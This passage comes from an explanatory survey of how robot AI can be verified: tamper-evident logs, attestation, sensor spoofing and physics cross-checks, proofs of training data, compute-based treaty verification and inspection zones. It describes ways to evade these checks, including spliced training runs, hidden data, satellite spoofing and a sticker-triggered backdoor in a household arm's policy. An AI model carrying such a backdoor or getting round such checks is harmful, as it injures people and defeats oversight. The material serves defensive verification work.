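A valid chain can still leave out events. If the drone's software never detected the person, the chain would have no entry for the detection and would still be valid. Someone could also delete entry 3, and entries 1 and 2 would still form a valid chain. *KNOX* (2026), which concerns generative models and not robots, describes a remedy for deletions. The verifier compares the end of the chain with a value signed by protected hardware. If there is no such value, the verifier accepts the chain only as the record of an unfinished run. Oswal and Cadeddu recommend that any exported log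 state which period it covers and whether it is complete. If the software cannot determine whether the log is complete, it should mark the log as incomplete, which their own system at first failed to do.

### Replaying a robot's estimate of the scene

An investigator may want to know what the drone's software had concluded about the landing area when it chose to descend. *Traceable World State* (Li, 2026) presents a format for recording the software's estimate of its surroundings. The estimate consists of objects and the relations between them, such as "box on counter", with confidence scores and references to the observations behind them. Each change produces a new numbered revision and is added to a hash chain. Applying the recorded changes in order to the first revision always gives the same result, so the investigator can rebuild the exact estimate that the planner used. The record could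 show, for example, that "landing area clear" was based on a single camera image with a confidence of 0.6.

Li tested the format on 103 simulated recordings of a humanoid robot, totalling 78,369 frames. Replay reproduced the final estimate exactly every time, and the software detected all 412 entries that Li had deliberately corrupted. The hashes and other additions made the logs only 1.7 per cent larger than plain ones.

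The prototype is too slow for a working robot because it rechecks the whole chain before adding each entry. Writing 500 entries took 52 seconds, whereas checking the finished chain once took 0.14 seconds, so the slowness looks fixable. Images can stay in separate storage, but the chain then protects an image only if an entry includes the image's hash.

Li's tests do not measure how accurate the estimates were. Replay reproduces a wrong estimate just as exactly as a right one.

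### Genuine software, unaltered record, wrong scene

A device can also sign sensor readings as it takes them. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) describes "proof of execution", in which protected hardware signs a statement that, after a fresh challenge, a particular function ran on a given input and produced a given output. Earlier versions had to suspend everything else on the device while the function ran. Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2025) removed that restriction in *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems*, which makes the method more practical for a drone in flight. The proof protects a reading starting when the device converts the physical measurement into a number.

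With all of these protections in place, it is tempting to argue as follows:

1. The software was genuine and ran as intended.
2. The record of what it received and computed is complete and unaltered.
3. Therefore, the robot saw what was there.

The conclusion does not follow. Imagine two flights in which the satellite receiver reports that the drone is above the landing pad. On the first flight, the signals come from satellites and the drone is above the pad. On the second, they come from a transmitter that imitates the satellites, and the drone is above a road. The receiver outputs the same numbers on both flights, so the same software produces the same record. Both premises are true of both flights, but the conclusion is true only of the first. Stronger cryptography would not help, because the two records contain the same readings. The argument also needs the premise that the readings matched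 the scene, and attestation provides no evidence for that.

Light can mislead a camera or a lidar, and radio signals can mislead a radar or a positioning receiver. An object or picture in the scene can mislead the perception software, as the poster of a truck did in an earlier test. A robot can also be misled by accident, as the delivery robot was when it collided with the glass shelter.

The designers of these systems generally acknowledge the gap. Joia Neto and his co-authors note that outside physical conditions can influence a program's inputs. In *IOT NOTARY*, Panwar, Sharma and colleagues (2019) describe an earlier system for sealing records of Wi-Fi connections in university buildings, and they assume that nobody can spoof the sensors.

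Wang and colleagues write that ARI may pick up traces of an attack on a sensor but cannot confirm one. In one test, they simulated jamming three out of every four satellite positioning messages. This disturbed the timing of the drone's navigation commands, and ARI's time stamps showed the disturbance. False positions that arrived on schedule would leave no such trace.

### Checking readings against the vehicle's physics

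To detect false readings, the drone needs evidence about its surroundings or its own motion that the deception does not control. *From bits to atoms* gives the example of comparing motion estimated from camera images with an inertial unit's readings. The monitor raises an alarm when

|Δv_camera − Δv_inertial| > ε

where each Δv is the change in velocity over the same short period and ε is a tolerance.

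For example, the camera images may make it look as if the drone has sped up from 5 to 9 metres per second in half a second. If the inertial unit measured a change of only 0.2 metres per second, the two measurements differ by 3.8 metres per second. The tolerance has to cover ordinary noise and timing errors. If the camera's estimate lags by a tenth of a second while the drone brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the two will differ by up to 0.4 metres per second even when nothing is wrong. A tolerance of 0.6 metres per second would allow for that and still detect the false motion.

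The drone's physical limits provide a second test, which can settle which of two disagreeing sensors to distrust. If the camera's estimate implies an acceleration of 8 metres per second squared but the motors can produce only 6, the estimate is almost certainly wrong, unless there was a collision or a violent gust.

Slow deception is harder to catch because errors in the inertial readings accumulate. The acceleration error in the taxiing example, 0.02 metres per second squared, would put the drone's estimated position off by 36 metres after a minute. A check over that period must tolerate a difference of at least 36 metres, so a false satellite position that drifted 30 metres from the true one could pass. An independent measurement of position, such as one from a downward-facing camera that recognises the markings on the landing pad, would limit the drift in the inertial estimate. An attacker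 would then have to deceive both the camera and the receiver consistently.

Checks on the vehicle's motion do not reveal a false obstacle, because the vehicle is moving as its sensors indicate. But a real obstacle should look larger as the vehicle approaches. An object 20 metres ahead should look a third larger after the vehicle has moved 5 metres towards it. A patch of interference that stays the same size in the image would fail this test. Because a poster is a physical object, it would pass, so detecting it still requires a comparison with lidar.

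The drone needs a safe response whether an attack or a fault set off the alarm. Hovering is a poor choice if the drone uses the suspect receiver to hold its position, because false signals could pull it sideways. Hovering or landing with the camera and inertial unit would be better, if their readings still agree. *From bits to atoms* likewise leaves the choice of how to stop to each robot's risk assessment.

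Attestation is useful here because the physics check is software, and an attacker who can divert the flight program might skip it. Wang and colleagues present ARI as a supplement to such detectors. A developer could put the check in a critical compartment and record the readings it compares. After a crash, an investigator could confirm that the check had run and rerun it with a smaller tolerance to look for a disagreement within the original tolerance.

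## Verifying how a robot's model was trained

Attestation can establish which weights a drone is running, but those weights came from a training run that ended weeks or months earlier, usually in a data centre. A buyer or regulator who wants to know what data was used has to trust the developer's account or find a way to check the training.

### Proof of training data

The most direct check is to repeat the whole run. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a government doing this for every developer would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers put together. Even an honest repeat would end in slightly different weights because of hardware noise. They propose a "proof of training data", in which the verifier re-runs only parts of the training:

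1. The developer hashes every training item and combines the hashes into a seed, a number that determines the model's random starting weights and the order of the data.
2. During training, the developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights so far.
3. The developer gives the verifier the data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints.
4. The verifier recomputes the seed and checks that the starting weights match it.
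5. For each segment between two checkpoints, the verifier samples about 1 per cent of the data and tests whether the model had just learned from it. The verifier also looks for unusual jumps in the weights or in the model's performance.
6. The verifier retrains the suspicious segments and a few random ones, and checks that the results come close to the saved checkpoints.

The seed prevents a developer from constructing an innocent-looking dataset to match finished weights. Changing one bit of one item in the dataset changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of all the data.

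The sampling test uses an effect that the researchers found in language models, which for a while fit the data they have just seen unusually well. The test gives each item a score:

score = average loss on held-out data − loss on the item

where loss measures how badly the model predicts something. The score should jump at the checkpoint just after the model trained on the item. If the declared order were false, an item would have an even chance of jumping by more than the median for the whole training set. Suppose 65 of 100 sampled items do so. The probability of that happening by luck is about 0.2 per cent.

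### What the method catches and what it costs

Choi and her co-authors trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in 18 segments and simulated several kinds of cheating. A developer might join the start of one training run to the end of another to hide what the second model learned before the join. The weights then jump at the join, and the later checkpoints show no sign of having memorized the data from before it. Filling the gap with averages of the two models removes the jump, but the averaged checkpoints have not learned the data they should have. The sampling test also detected segments where the developer had skipped as little as 5 per cent of the declared data.

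Hidden extra data is harder to find, because the verifier cannot test for items that nobody has declared. The team added 5 per cent computer code, about 25 million tokens (words or parts of words), to one segment of ordinary text. A jump in the weights showed which segment to retrain, and retraining revealed the addition. The method would miss a modest addition to a few segments, so it cannot yet detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers.

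The new tests cost the verifier about 1.3 per cent of the computing used for training. For each segment the verifier computes losses on four samples, each 1 per cent of the segment's size, and computing a loss takes about a third of the work of training on an item:

(4 × 0.01) / 3 ≈ 0.013

This leaves out the retraining, which adds another 5.6 per cent for each segment retrained in a run with 18 segments. If a developer cheated in one segment without leaving a visible jump, retraining three segments at random would have only a one in six chance of finding it. If the cheating affected nine segments, the chance would be about 90 per cent.

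The method has several important limits for robots. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error, because the data does not exist in advance. The experiments covered only language models, and Choi and colleagues warn that the sampling test may need adjusting for models trained on many passes through a small dataset, as many robot policies are. Robot policies also often start from a large model that another company trained. Unless that company also shares its records, the proof covers only the last stage of training. The verifier must also receive the training data, which for a household robot may include video of people's homes.

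### Replaying, sampling or proving every step

Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum affects the result. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01 after rounding. Different processors add in different orders, and the differences grow over a training run. This problem can be solved, but the solution has drawbacks.

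In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe a language model that their company, Gensyn, trained with every such order fixed. Anyone can replay a training step on an ordinary computer and get the published result, bit for bit. No single auditor could replay the whole run, so the company wants many people to check different steps. Training this way cost about five times as much as usual. Exact replay matters because, as Donaghy and colleagues note, a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, far fewer than the 25 million tokens in the GPT-2 test. However, the audit relies on Gensyn's proprietary library of operations, so a sceptical auditor would want to examine that too.

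Recording every training step and replaying only a few takes less computation. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) object that the 2023 method can miss undeclared data, because a model can show every sign of having learned the declared data and still have learned from other data as well. Their software adds an entry to a signed chain at each update, with hashes of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after. It then replays randomly chosen updates. A verifier can check whether the developer used a particular item or, if the training data is open, whether the developer left it out. For a model with 2 billion weights, training took up to 19 per cent longer and used up to 11 per cent more memory. The fast version makes the strong assumption that a developer with full control of the machines and a reason to cheat cannot forge or alter a disguised program running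 on them.

Cryptographic proofs could in principle verify the whole training run without revealing the data or the weights. According to *OVIG* (2026), such proofs still require heavy computation and are hard to use for routine training of large models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes for each training step of an image network. At that rate, proving a run of 18,000 steps, the length of the GPT-2 run, would take about six months.

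Liang and colleagues instead have the developer prove a test result. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves the model's score on them without revealing its weights. This order prevents the developer from tuning the model to the questions. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights. The proof doesn't verify the training data, but a trustworthy test score may be more useful to a robot's buyer than a list of that data.

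### From robot recordings to released policies

Robot developers can also lose track of how they trained their own models. A team records a batch of attempts, discards some, retrains the policy, tests it and repeats the cycle. Six months later, nobody may know why a particular recording went into version 14. *RoboLineage* (2026) presents open-source software that tracks this history. It links each recording to the review that accepted or rejected it, freezes the chosen recordings before training, and links the resulting policy to that frozen dataset, its parent policy and the code version. It also records test results and the decision to release, hold or withdraw the policy.

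AI models do much of the reviewing. On 500 recordings covering 25 tasks, their decisions about how to use each recording matched the experts' in 96.4 per cent of cases, and they accepted into the training data about 2 per cent of the recordings that the experts had rejected. Policies trained on the software's selections succeeded in 92.7 per cent of tests, against 93.1 per cent for those trained on the experts' selections. Staff time for a cycle of 30 recordings fell from 130 minutes to 54. The history took up 68 kilobytes per recording, less than a thousandth the size of the raw data.

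The researchers tested the whole system, so these results do not show how much the history contributed by itself. *RoboLineage* also depends on the team wanting accurate records, since a company that trains on a secret batch can leave it out of the system. It would be most useful after an honest mistake. If a batch of recordings turned out to be mislabeled, the team could trace every policy trained on it.

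### Why international proposals count chips

Governments trying to limit each other's AI would face developers with much stronger reasons to cheat. Many proposals therefore start with computing power. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of training.

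Computing is a practical choice because, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes, the most capable models need enormous amounts of it, in large sites that are hard to hide. Chips can also be counted and withheld, whereas anyone can copy data or code. One company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Inspectors could begin with simple methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave.

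Counting chips does not reveal what they compute. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, argues that totals are too coarse to catch a covert project. The paper proposes putting devices on the network cables to record signed hashes of the traffic. Inspectors could later demand the data behind a random sample of the hashes. The design also needs guards, cameras and controlled entry to the building.

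Opinions differ on how soon any of this could work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) concludes that checking compliance with rules on data-centre AI appears possible within a few years, given serious effort. The UN board reports that expert estimates for building verification into chips range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues were still exploring the possibilities and limits of cooperation between the two countries.

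Robots are much harder to inspect than data centres. Ten thousand chips can fit in one guarded building, but a fleet of ten thousand household robots is spread across homes whose owners have not agreed to inspections. The robots also move, break down, change hands and receive updates overnight. Random sampling would help. If 1 per cent of the fleet ran an unapproved model, inspecting 300 robots would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that did. But the result would hold only until the next update, and it would not show how the other robots behaved in use.

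Their chips also fall below the thresholds. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, limit their scheme to projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, because checking smaller projects could mean intruding on consumer hardware. MIRI, a research institute that has proposed such agreements, likewise considers most processors outside data centres too weak to need monitoring for now (*Summary*, 2026). These limits are sensible for a treaty about the most powerful models, but such a treaty would not cover a policy trained on 60 demonstrations, even though a robot running that policy could drop a pan of boiling water on someone.

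### Inspecting what the AI can control

An inspector may not need to understand a model or its training if the model cannot control the dangerous function. In *AI Verification*, a report for a security research centre at Georgetown University, Mittelsteadt (2021) applies this idea to military drones. The owner divides the drone's systems into "verification zones", which inspectors may examine, and "quarantine zones", which stay secret. Inspectors assume that a quarantine zone contains AI.

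To check that only a person can fire the weapon, the inspectors examine the weapon-release system and trace where its commands come from. The fuel system can stay secret. The inspectors can rule out AI control if all the commands come from a transparent zone with a human operator, but not if any can come from a quarantine zone. A "checkpoint", a small piece of software between zones, can block forbidden commands and gives the inspectors one short program to read.

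The same inspection would suit a hospital robot that carries a locked drug cabinet. If the lock accepts commands only from a nurse's keypad, the learned policy cannot open it, whatever data it was trained on. The inspection is less useful for the motors in the robot's arm, because the policy has to control them. It could establish only that every command to the motors passes through a safety filter.

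A checkpoint can also give a misleading impression of human control. Mittelsteadt would have the checkpoint let through target coordinates from a navigation AI but block the command to fire, so the person who fires may be approving a target the AI chose. He warns that existing machines may be too interconnected to divide this way, and that the owner could change the software as soon as the inspectors leave. To detect such a change, he proposes storing a hash of the inspected code and checking the software against it later, much as attestation does for a drone's flight software.

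### What only the training record can expose

The best reason to check how a robot's model was trained is that some faults don't show in the robot's behaviour until it is too late, and others never show. For example, a company might train a household robot arm on video from customers' bedrooms without permission. The arm could fold laundry well, and monitoring its motions, forces and camera images would not detect anything wrong. The misuse could be discovered only from the training record or from someone who knew about the video.

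Poisoned data is more dangerous. For example, 20 of 10,000 demonstrations might teach the arm to open its gripper whenever a small yellow sticker is in view. The arm would pass every test without a sticker, then drop a glass on a child in a kitchen that has one. A monitor for unfamiliar images may not raise an alarm, because the sticker was in the training data. A failure detector may detect the failure only once the glass is falling. Someone reviewing the demonstrations could find the problem before the robot is sold.

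Review can still miss poisoned demonstrations. Checking 100 of the 10,000 demonstrations at random would miss all 20 poisoned ones about four times in five. An exact replay of the training would confirm that the company used these demonstrations and no others, so the reviewer would know which data to check but would still have to recognise the poisoned ones.

Unapproved versions can be just as hard to notice. A maker might test one policy, then install another that performs a little better on most tasks. The new policy could work well for months, even though the safety tests and any failure detector fitted to the old policy no longer applied. A maker might also hide an earlier stage of training by starting from weights already trained on forbidden data. The 2023 method would expose this because it fixes the starting weights.

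A safety filter could limit the harm from some of these faults. For example, it could cap the arm's speed over the child even if no one knew about the sticker. But it would not reveal the cause, and every arm with that policy would still have the fault.

### From known training to known behaviour

It is tempting to go further and treat a verified training history as evidence of how a robot will behave. The argument needs a number of premises:

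1. The developer trained this model on this data with this code.
2. The robot runs the same model.
3. The robot has the same sensors and body as the robots that supplied the data.
4. The surrounding software is the same.
5. The robot meets conditions like those in the data.
6. Training on that data fixes what the model does in such conditions.
7. Therefore, someone who knows the training knows how the robot will behave.

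Proof of training data supports only the first premise. A hash can confirm the robot runs the same model, but makers often compress a model to fit a robot's processor, and compression changes the model's weights. The proofs by Liang and colleagues also apply to a copy with rounded weights. The hash, the tests and the training record must all refer to the version the robot uses.

The robot's body can change while the model stays the same. Gripper pads wear smooth, and a repair shop may fit a different lens. An update can also change the software around the model, such as the program that crops its images or smooths its motions, without changing the weights.

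The training data is more informative about conditions. A list of the kitchens, lighting and objects it includes helps engineers define the operating domain, and if something is obviously missing, such as glass tables, that is a good reason to test the robot with it. However, the robot's small errors can move it into positions that were not in any demonstration.

After training, the same weights, given the same inputs and random numbers on the same hardware, will normally produce the same output. Training fixes behaviour in that sense, but a person who has the data and the weights still can't work out that behaviour by inspecting them. The UN board considers current techniques inadequate for verifying the inner workings of the most advanced models. Even the developers may be surprised, as when Waymo released a known software version in August 2025 and its cars began to drive past stopped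 school buses.

### A camera five centimetres lower

Suppose a household arm has a camera on a mast 60 centimetres above the table. After a repair, a technician remounts the camera at 55 centimetres, at the same angle. A cup stands 50 centimetres from the mast. If the policy learned to judge distance from where the base of a cup appears in the image, it will now place the cup at

50 × 60/55 = 54.5 centimetres

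and reach 4.5 centimetres too far, probably knocking the cup over.

| Premise | After the repair | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Known training | Still true | Replay of the training |
| Same model | Still true | Hash of the weights |
| Same sensors and body | False, because the camera is lower | Measuring the mount |
| Same surrounding software | True, but any stored camera height is now wrong | Software hash, then recalibration |
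| Conditions like the data | Same kitchen, but from a viewpoint the data may lack | Comparison with training images |
| Training fixes behaviour | The same weights now produce a different reach | Tests with the lower camera |

The gripper might still reach the cup. It also appears in the image, so a policy that steers by the gap between gripper and cup might correct itself as it gets closer. The policy could also have learned to handle different camera heights from demonstrations recorded at several of them. The training record would show whether such demonstrations exist, but it would take a test to find out whether they were enough.

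A simple runtime check could catch the shift before the arm reaches the cup by comparing the fingertip positions calculated from the joint sensors and the camera. When the joint sensors place the fingertips just above the table, 40 centimetres from the mast, the camera software, which still uses the old height, places them at about 43.6. With a tolerance of 2 centimetres, the monitor would stop the arm. An engineer could not tell from the alarm alone whether the camera had moved or a joint sensor had failed, but could then check the training history. *RoboLineage*, for example, stores a profile of each robot that includes the coordinate frames of its cameras, and comparing this with the repaired mast would probably explain the alarm.

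### The two kinds of verification compared

Training has to be checked for each version of a model, but one check can cover every robot that runs that version. Runtime assurance has to be done on each robot for as long as it works. Checking the training also usually requires a developer who is willing to open its records.

| | Verifying training | Runtime assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Which data, code and computing produced this model? | Is this robot within its safe limits, and can it stay there? |
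| Access needed | Data, code and checkpoints, or the data centre | The robot's sensors and commands, and the power to intervene |
| Cost | From about 1.3 per cent of training, plus any retraining, to five times the usual cost for exact replay | Extra sensors and computing on every robot, delays and unnecessary stops |
| Timing | Before release or after an incident, and again after retraining | While the robot works, early enough for the fallback to help |
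| Typical blind spot | A change in the robot or its surroundings, such as a lower camera | Forbidden data, dormant backdoors and objects that every sensor misses |
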